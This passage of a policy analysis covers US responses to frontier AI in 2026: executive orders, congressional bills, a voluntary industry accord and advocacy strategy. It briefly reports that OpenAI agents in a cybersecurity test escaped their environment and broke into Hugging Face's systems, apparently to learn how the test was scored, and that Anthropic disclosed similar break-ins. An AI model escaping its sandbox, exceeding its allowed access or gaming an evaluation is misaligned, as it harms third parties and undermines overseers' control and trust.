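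The best evidence for the image is that the framework leaves out open models as capable as Mythos. If fear of hacking alone had shaped the policy, officials would have wanted to see such a model first, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia had all spoken against early limits on open models.

Without the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the June 2026 order would probably not have been issued, since nothing else that spring explains why an administration that was fighting state AI laws began to want early access to models. The policy image seems to have determined which dangers counted and how far the response could go. Officials also had a proposal available, because CAISI and its British counterpart had been arranging voluntary tests with companies for some time. The order largely took this existing practice, narrowed it to hacking and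 put other people in charge.

| Entry | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Event | Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public |
| Attention | Members of both parties raised AI dangers, Mythos among them, at a House roundtable on 16 April; the treasury secretary discussed the model with Wall Street executives |
| Agenda | White House meeting with Anthropic on 17 April; a draft order in May, which Trump declined to sign on 21 May |
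| Decision | Executive Order 14409 on 2 June; a voluntary framework dated 31 July; separately, export controls on two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June |
| What remained | The order, with no power to block a release; a framework still unpublished in November; CAISI with testing agreements but a smaller role and, in August, no permanent director; no statute |

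## The July 2026 break-in and the autumn that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Members of Congress proposed bills that same week, but congressional leaders did not treat AI as urgent until September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Senators then negotiated for three weeks without result. President Trump got the leading companies to sign a voluntary accord instead, and Congress had not passed a safety law by the November election.

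### Bills in July

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill requiring companies to build a "kill switch" into their most powerful models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) tied the bill directly to the break-in. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

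On the same day, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the Republican sponsors, said in a release from Rep. Trahan's office that the break-in was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The break-in helped the sponsors make their case, but the bill came out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published in early June, which would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported at the time that a safety group thought the plan did too little about advanced AI.

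Little followed in August. Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 4 August, but mainly about how officials were treating new models under the June order (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), an example of the institutional friction that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

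### Why the alarm came in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and warned that some people developing AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) gives the figure as views, which is more plausible because one person can account for many views.

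Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and other prominent researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings in earlier years. This time, important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also recently called for "extreme caution".

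Coxon's resignation did more than the July break-in to move the leaders of Congress, even though the break-in fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better. Nobody at OpenAI had planned the break-in, and it had an identifiable victim. Coxon chose when to resign and what to write, so his act was closer to the protest rally that Birkland excludes.

The calendar is part of the explanation. News of the break-in came in late July, shortly before Congress normally leaves for August. Coxon posted on the day after Labor Day, when members usually return, and eight weeks before an election.

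A legislator could also reasonably have seen the break-in as a security failure that the companies would fix. OpenAI announced it and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, about a week apart, and both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring. Nobody was hurt, and the best-known victim was another AI company.

Coxon and his colleagues made that harder to believe, because they were the people who would have to do the fixing. Their warnings gave the July incident a meaning it had not clearly had before. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent break-ins by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. The September events drew attention to the evidence from July. DeLeo and colleagues' point that policy windows tend to open as experience accumulates fits this sequence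 better than any account based on a single event.

Coxon's influence can't be measured because too much else happened in the same few days. OpenAI published its own call for regulation the day after his posts, and Congress might have turned to AI that month without him. The News International gives his resignation too much credit for bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto one bill, which it says a decade of hearings had failed to do. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had already taken a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress.

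### Three weeks in the Senate

OpenAI's essay of 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), borrowed Kingdon's term for its title. Lehane argued that the prospect of AI speeding up AI research demanded more than voluntary commitments. He asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with common testing requirements, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents. These would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. He also wanted companies to notify an organisation if their models got past its security during development or testing and reached protected systems or confidential information, much as happened in the July break-in.

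Lehane wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns", and that supporters should accept bills they would not have designed themselves. Until then OpenAI would back state legislation, including four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse.

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Thune and Klobuchar were working on it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In 2025 Cruz had tried to stop states from enforcing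 their AI laws without offering a federal standard to replace them, so the draft was a considerable shift for him.

Opposition formed within a few days. On 14 September, Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world was a "hoax", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to pass, and that Republican senators had hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that Tuesday. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

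Several other bills were competing with the draft by then. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on theirs, which they had introduced a year earlier. Under their bill, the Energy Department would test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". In the House, Lieu promoted the kill switch bill, and Obernolte and Trahan promoted the FRONTIER Act.

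John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a smaller bill, a kill switch measure, by unanimous consent. His bill would leave the switch under the companies' control. The House bill of the same name, from Lieu and Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, so only that version would help if a company refused to turn off its own model. Kennedy thought any larger AI bill was impossible before the election and unlikely in the weeks after it. On 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the election was "essentially shut".

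The House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would end after Election Day, and Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A Senate bill therefore could not have become law before November, however quickly the negotiators worked.

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. The same day, he blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days' access to new models, compared with the voluntary 30 days in the June order. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, promised to keep trying after a Republican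 objection stopped his AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

Cruz also blocked a bill by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would let people sue over AI deepfakes. He objected to it on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. Blackburn had abandoned their compromise on state AI laws in 2025, and the two still disagreed about how to regulate AI.

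Congress was better prepared in September 2026 than in 2023, when a lack of drafts partly explained its failure. It had at least four texts from members of both parties, and a major developer was asking for regulation. That leaves the politics stream as the main explanation. The president and the Speaker opposed new rules, the calendar left almost no time, and the negotiators could not agree among themselves. The number of bills may also have hurt, because each group of sponsors was asking leaders for a vote on a different one.

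### What the White House did instead

Trump and Johnson invited the heads of the AI companies to the White House on 29 September. Trump signed an accord there with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against unintended access to systems, presumably included because of the summer's break-ins.

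Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text suggests that writing the steps into law may make sense over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

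The accord copies the structure of American corporate accounting, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In accounting, though, a statute imposes those duties, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such penalties. Its auditors also check a company's own controls and report to its own board, so a company with undemanding controls could pass. Congress strengthened the accounting duties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also followed a pair of events. Enron collapsed in December 2001, but the Senate did not pass its bill until the following July, three weeks after WorldCom admitted a huge fraud.

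Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it had little to do with safety. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order tells agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Earlier in the day, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It appears to be the group of about ten people he had promised would oversee the companies' self-policing. The force has since set the accord's only known deadline. Developers of frontier models are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

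| Measure | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | Nothing in law |
| Executive order, 29 September | New wording: "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" | Federal agencies must change their vocabulary |
| Super Intelligence Force, announced 4 October | Outside safety auditors hired by 31 December | No statute backs the deadline, and no penalty for missing it is known |

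The deadline may still work, because companies that remember the export controls Commerce imposed on Anthropic in June may not want to miss it. Hashim and colleagues say a proposal to license advanced models would formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, the official description of the system as voluntary is misleading, and companies face an unwritten requirement that courts cannot easily review.

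If every company complies, outside audits will start a year or more before an Illinois statute requires them in 2028. Unlike the statute, the Force depends on the president's continued interest.

The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so it does not seem to have ended them. It may have made them harder to restart, because Republicans could now point to an agreement the president had arranged. The commitments of 2023 may have had a similar effect. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's incidents. Amodei, standing among the signatories, said the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

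### Declarations abroad

Other governments also settled for promises. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

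On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot require any country to do so. The most concrete international result of the autumn may be the channel for handling AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in late September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Within days Trump played it down, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" when America was leading.

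### The case against haste

Johnson argued against acting quickly. He thought the warnings that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated, and that a company that wanted to slow down could do so without a government order. He said a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He also found it suspicious that industry leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them.

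The argument about a moratorium did not apply to most of the bills. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont planned one to pause AI development. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a testing programme, and Kennedy wanted a switch that companies would control themselves, neither of which would have stopped anyone from building a model.

The claim about existing powers is stronger, as the export controls of June showed. But neither export law nor criminal law specifies in advance what a safe release requires, and Gillibrand and her colleagues had called the oversight of models opaque. Companies might prefer a published rule to a power that officials can use without warning.

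The best evidence for self-policing came from OpenAI, which halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord. Sam Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A Republican could fairly ask what a law would have added. Coxon would answer that the companies are more focused on beating each other than on safety, so a company that slows down today may not do so when a rival is about to overtake it. Much of the disagreement between Johnson and the people who want rules is about how often companies will put safety first when they risk falling behind competitors, and a few months of good behaviour are not enough to settle it.

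Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, took a middle position. He rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out first how to regulate itself and what should happen to those who broke the rules. Congress could then put some of that into law. The accord follows roughly this order. The danger is that Congress never takes the last step, as Downs would expect the public to have lost interest by then.

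Some people who wanted strong rules also had reason to prefer delay. A bill passed in September would probably have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Cantwell and some safety advocates did not trust a hurried federal standard to be as good. Lehane thought the greater risk was "waiting too long" to take a first step, and expected Congress to improve the law later. Baumgartner and Jones's work gives some reason to doubt that Congress would, because it describes long periods in which policy barely changes. The mistakes in a hurried law could last as long as its benefits, but if Congress waited and no other window opened, there could be no law for just as long.

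### The next Congress and three bills

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, so from January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and she set out six principles for legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

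An election can open a policy window in the politics stream, but this one changed only part of the government. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Most Senate bills also need sixty votes. Democrats can now hold hearings and call witnesses on their own, but they still need Republican support to pass a law.

By early December the proposals were much stronger than they had been in July. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government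 block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Standards | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |
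| Power to block | The commerce secretary can stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, and can issue emergency halting orders | No release without approval | The government can block dangerous models |
| State law | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |
| Republican sponsor | One | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act would cover models that a company uses only internally as well as those it releases, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so the victim of a similar break-in could seek compensation without relying on the company's goodwill.

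It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of AI development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into them, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Johnson's objection about slowing down applies much better to this bill than to anything on offer in September. CAISI would also need far more staff and authority than it has now, and officials told it a few months ago to stop publishing its evaluations.

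Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission for every covered release, an arrangement close to the licensing agency Altman asked Congress for in 2023. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would let officials block a dangerous model without first setting binding standards, so a company could find it hard to predict what would lead to a refusal. Being less prescriptive might make the bill easier to pass, but it has lost its main Republican sponsor. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, who led the July version with her.

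The proposals have changed most on state law. The June draft, the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the September Senate draft would all have overridden at least some state laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. People who feared a weak national standard gained from the delay. But pre-emption was one of the things Republicans and many companies wanted from a federal law, so removing it gives them less reason to support one.

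The SAFE AI Act's timetable is a weakness. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in July 2027, those provisions would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. That president could decide how hard to enforce rules that no company had yet had to follow.

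Some evidence suggests that attention to the subject has not faded as Downs would predict. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on Democrats' plans for AI, and Transformer published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. Moran has argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just disclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which helps keep attention on AI. Still, voters can support a slowdown without considering it an important issue.

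Solender observes that Congress is most likely to cooperate across parties after a crisis, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022. Two of those laws passed nearly a year or more after the crises he mentions, COVID-19 and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, so by that standard three months without a law is not yet a failure.

All three proposals will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. No one knows yet whether any will pass, whether Trump would sign it, or whether the companies will have hired their auditors by the end of December.

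| Entry | The July break-in and the September resignation |
|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026; Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September |
| Attention | More than 100 million views of Coxon's posts within days; public agreement from serving Anthropic staff |
| Agenda | Kill switch bill and FRONTIER Act on 23 July; Senate talks and several rival bills in September; three stronger proposals by early December |
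| Decision | No federal statute; a voluntary accord on 29 September and the Super Intelligence Force in October; the Paris Call in November |
| What remained | Too early to judge. In early December the accord and the Force were in place, with a deadline of 31 December for outside auditors and no known penalty |

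## How advocates and companies use a window

Congress had several AI safety bills to choose from in the autumn of 2026 and passed none. Advocates and companies had spent years preparing for such a moment by drafting bills, hiring lobbyists and raising money for elections. The evidence about which preparations work is thin: one good experiment on state legislators, a few less directly relevant experiments, an election, and the cases since ChatGPT.

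### What gets a legislator's attention

Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports an experiment on how legislators respond to people who want them to act on AI. In late 2021 the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to send more than 7,300 US state legislative offices one of three kinds of email, chosen at random for each office. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

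| Email | What it offered | Engagement compared with the background email |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A narrative about AI, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error | 34% higher |
| Expert information | Neutral facts, with a fact sheet | 28% higher |
| Background | A description of the think tank and a link to its website | Baseline |

Each of the three kinds of email came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, and registrations for and attendance at a webinar for legislators that December.

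The gap between 34 and 28 percent is too small to show that stories work better than facts. The ethical version also did as well as the competitive one, and this held regardless of party, according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). Federal documents from the same period hardly mentioned people harmed by AI. The experiment suggests that state legislators, at least, would have paid attention if someone had told them about these people.

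Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, and so did those in better-staffed legislatures. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the staffing finding, since the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need the information most.

A click takes little effort and doesn't show support, since a legislator who plans to vote against a bill may well want to read about it first. In many offices, an aide probably clicked. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI policy was a novelty and no policy window was open. Legislators in states new to the subject engaged more, so the effect may well be smaller now that nearly every legislature has debated AI.

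More recent research on persuasion about AI risk is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard University event. One question repeated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to the paper, 70 percent of American voters agreed with that statement in a July 2023 poll, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Attendees had already chosen to hear about the subject, and a before-and-after survey has no comparison group, so the method can't show how voters in general would react.

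Experiments on other subjects come closer to measuring support for a policy. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes randomly assigning briefings on real bills among about 75 legislators in a Southern legislature. The briefings affected their positions. Other research discussed in the interview found that when legislators join a new committee, the colleagues who usually co-sponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. An advocate with little time may therefore do better to brief one trusted committee member than to write to every legislator.

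Mass emails may also be losing their value. Cornell researchers sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human messages and 15.4 percent of the AI ones. GPT-3 was crude by today's standards. Anyone who wants to fake a public outcry while a window is open can now do it cheaply, and legislators who know this have reason to discount real letters too.

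### Waiting for a warning shot

In debates about AI safety, a warning shot is an incident bad enough to show that AI is dangerous but not so bad that it is too late to respond. One strategy is to draft a bill before such an incident happens. Kingdon's work supports this, since most policy windows close before anyone has drafted a usable proposal. So does the history of drug law, in which Congress twice passed already drafted bills after a scandal.

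Preparing a bill before a policy window opens assumes that its advocates will still be active when it does. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, published the full text of a bill to license advanced AI. The group ran out of money and closed in 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

It also assumes that officials will recognise the incident as a warning. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, argued in 2022 that warning shots would probably change little. His main evidence was that governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19 killed millions of people, even though some scientists suspected that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic. President Trump did restrict federal funding for such research by executive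 order in May 2025. The five-year delay supports Soares's doubts about how quickly governments would act more than his doubts about whether they would act at all.

The July 2026 break-in is the best test so far, and the result was mixed. Leaders treated it as a warning only after Jacob Coxon resigned, and even then no bill passed, although drafts were ready. A ready draft seems necessary for a quick law but far from sufficient.

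Waiting for harm also means letting it happen, which Scott Wiener gave as his reason for not waiting when he proposed SB 1047. The first serious accident may not be small enough to learn from, and officials may not learn the lesson advocates want them to, as the gun laws that followed mass shootings show.

### Building while it is quiet

Seismologists got a national earthquake programme in 1977 by working steadily between disasters. The AI equivalent would be to build up a testing office, or a network of sympathetic state legislators, before an alarming event. Jack Clark proposed something of this kind in June 2025 when he asked for more money for CAISI.

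*Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* gives a general reason to expect this to work. The 2026 preprint argues that when Congress needs help from the executive branch, an agency's capacity to make policy determines whether Congress listens to it. CAISI's experience in 2026 fits this argument well. It had the right expertise but lost its role on the subject to the NSA and the Treasury, which had far more staff and standing. Britain's better-funded institute kept its role.

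Some groups do similar work in state capitals. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in early January. The article presents this as left-wing influence on Republican states. The Secure AI Project, which does not publish its donors, replied that it supports legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly wants guardrails in every state where it works.

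Quiet advocacy depends on legislators acting without a focusing event, which the history of SB 53 shows they sometimes will. It also needs patient donors, because a foundation can more easily see what a campaign achieved after a break-in than what a dozen meetings achieved in a year without an incident.

### Taking a weak step or refusing it

In *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (Raw Story, 2026), Josh Hawley called the AI testing bill he had written with Richard Blumenthal "pretty modest" but said Congress needed something. OpenAI's Chris Lehane similarly argued that September for passing an imperfect law and improving it later.

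The argument assumes that Congress will return to the issue, and federal drug law gives some idea of how long that might take. Congress passed the first general food and drug law in 1906 and strengthened it only after scandals, in 1938 and 1962. More recently, Grok exposed gaps in the TAKE IT DOWN Act that Congress had still not filled eleven months later.

Evidence from the states gives more support to Lehane's view. Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California had dropped to pass SB 53, and no legislature had to amend its own law. A weak first law seems safer when any of the fifty state legislatures can pass a stronger one.

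People who oppose weak measures fear that legislators will then consider the issue dealt with. The evidence for this since 2022 is poor. The company commitments of July 2023 came before a stronger executive order, and the promises in the September 2026 accord came before three bills stronger than anything Congress had considered that summer.

Pre-emption makes a much bigger difference. A weak federal law that leaves the states alone does little harm to safety advocates, while one that overrides state laws takes away the venues where they have had the most success. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) objected to blocking the states when Congress seemed unable to act. Maria Cantwell opposed the September draft out of a similar worry.

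### Making a measure last

The cases suggest several choices that help a measure to survive, though each has a catch.

A statute is harder to reverse than an executive order. After an administration rescinded its predecessor's policies, the Civitas Institute, a conservative think tank in Texas, also argued that Congress should lead on AI instead of the executive. Passing a statute takes longer, but an order can keep a policy in place in the meantime, as Biden's order on investment in Chinese AI did until Congress wrote the limits into law.

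When a bill or order names an agency, everyone knows who is responsible. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put its testing programme in the Energy Department, while the June 2026 order left companies unsure whom to call. Naming an agency also gives opponents something to abolish, which is one reason to put a new office inside an existing agency that has other work.

The easiest way to end a programme quietly is to withhold its funding. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, in 1990, but the board did not start work until 1998 because it had no money. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technologies, but never repealed the law that set up the office. Industry fees can protect an agency from this, and the FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. But Congress has to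 renew those fees every five years, and the companies negotiate the terms, which gives them some influence over the agency that reviews their drugs.

Regular reports bring a subject back to officials even when nobody is alarmed. Under SB 53, a California department must recommend updates to the law every year. A legislature can ignore a report, but the report gives someone in government a reason to keep working on the subject and advocates a date to organise around.

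Patashnik's work on reform suggests that a measure is also more likely to last if some group would lose from its repeal. The audits in Illinois may create such a group, unlike disclosure rules, because auditors will want to keep the business. But the auditors will depend on fees from the companies they examine, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

Whatever makes a law hard to repeal also makes its mistakes hard to fix. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting officials change technical details. The European Commission, for example, can revise the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law.

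### The case against rules made in alarm

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues that an administration that responds to every advance in AI with "panic and heavier regulation" does not really have a policy. Londoño reasons that more powerful models will keep coming, so a government that gives way now will probably impose harsher rules on the next model. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* asks Congress to require strong empirical evidence for any AI rule and to avoid creating a new AI regulator.

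This view extends beyond libertarians. In February, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, warned colleagues not to slow AI down to ease voters' fears before the midterms. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Liccardo, 2026) argues that regulation will not stop AI and that slower American progress would let China write the rules. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, objects to state laws "grounded in concerns about existential risk". It argues that such laws make companies experiment less, and that experiments may be the best way to learn how to reduce the risks.

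The export controls of June 2026 are the strongest evidence for these critics. Officials acted in haste, Anthropic's customers lost access to two useful models for over two weeks, and the government did not publish its order at the time. The secret framework that followed may well favour the large firms that took part in the discussions.

SB 53 and its successors fit the charge much less well. SB 53 did not result from an alarm, and it spares smaller developers its heavier duties and bans no products. Requiring evidence before regulating is also a problem for rare disasters, because waiting for evidence would mean waiting for the disaster. Incident reports can provide some evidence earlier, so people who want evidence-based regulation have some reason to support them.

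Critics say big developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. But Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses the companies of warning about danger while fighting safeguards. Both can be true of the same company, depending on the bill.

Warnings that prove unfounded may make people less likely to believe the next one. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, in February 2019 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and people have cited the episode ever since as a reason to doubt AI warnings. Tornado warnings provide good evidence that false alarms do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false.

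AI warnings have not visibly lost credibility so far. Americans' concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, officials took the warning seriously within days. But a prediction about AI can stay unresolved for years, whereas a tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour. Safety groups would be wise to say what they expect to happen and by when, even if a vaguer warning is easier to defend.

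Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that because Trump can veto any bill, the new Democratic majority could use the opportunity to pass a light law that deals with the main concerns. Someone who wants a strong law could accept this reasoning as a case for Lehane's first step.

### Lobbyists

Companies have far more lobbyists in Washington than safety groups do. The consumer group Public Citizen searched lobbying disclosures for AI, self-driving vehicles and data centres, and found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on these subjects in 2025 (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026, *Generative Influence*). That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 lobbyists in 2022. The number had been flat before ChatGPT. Companies and their trade groups did 82 percent of the hiring in 2025, counting each lobbyist once per client. The US Chamber of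 Commerce had 91 lobbyists, and Microsoft had 63.

The other 18 percent includes unions and universities, so safety groups make up only part of it. The figures also count people who spend all year on AI together with people who mentioned it once. They leave out some lobbying, such as when a data centre company writes only "energy infrastructure" on the form.

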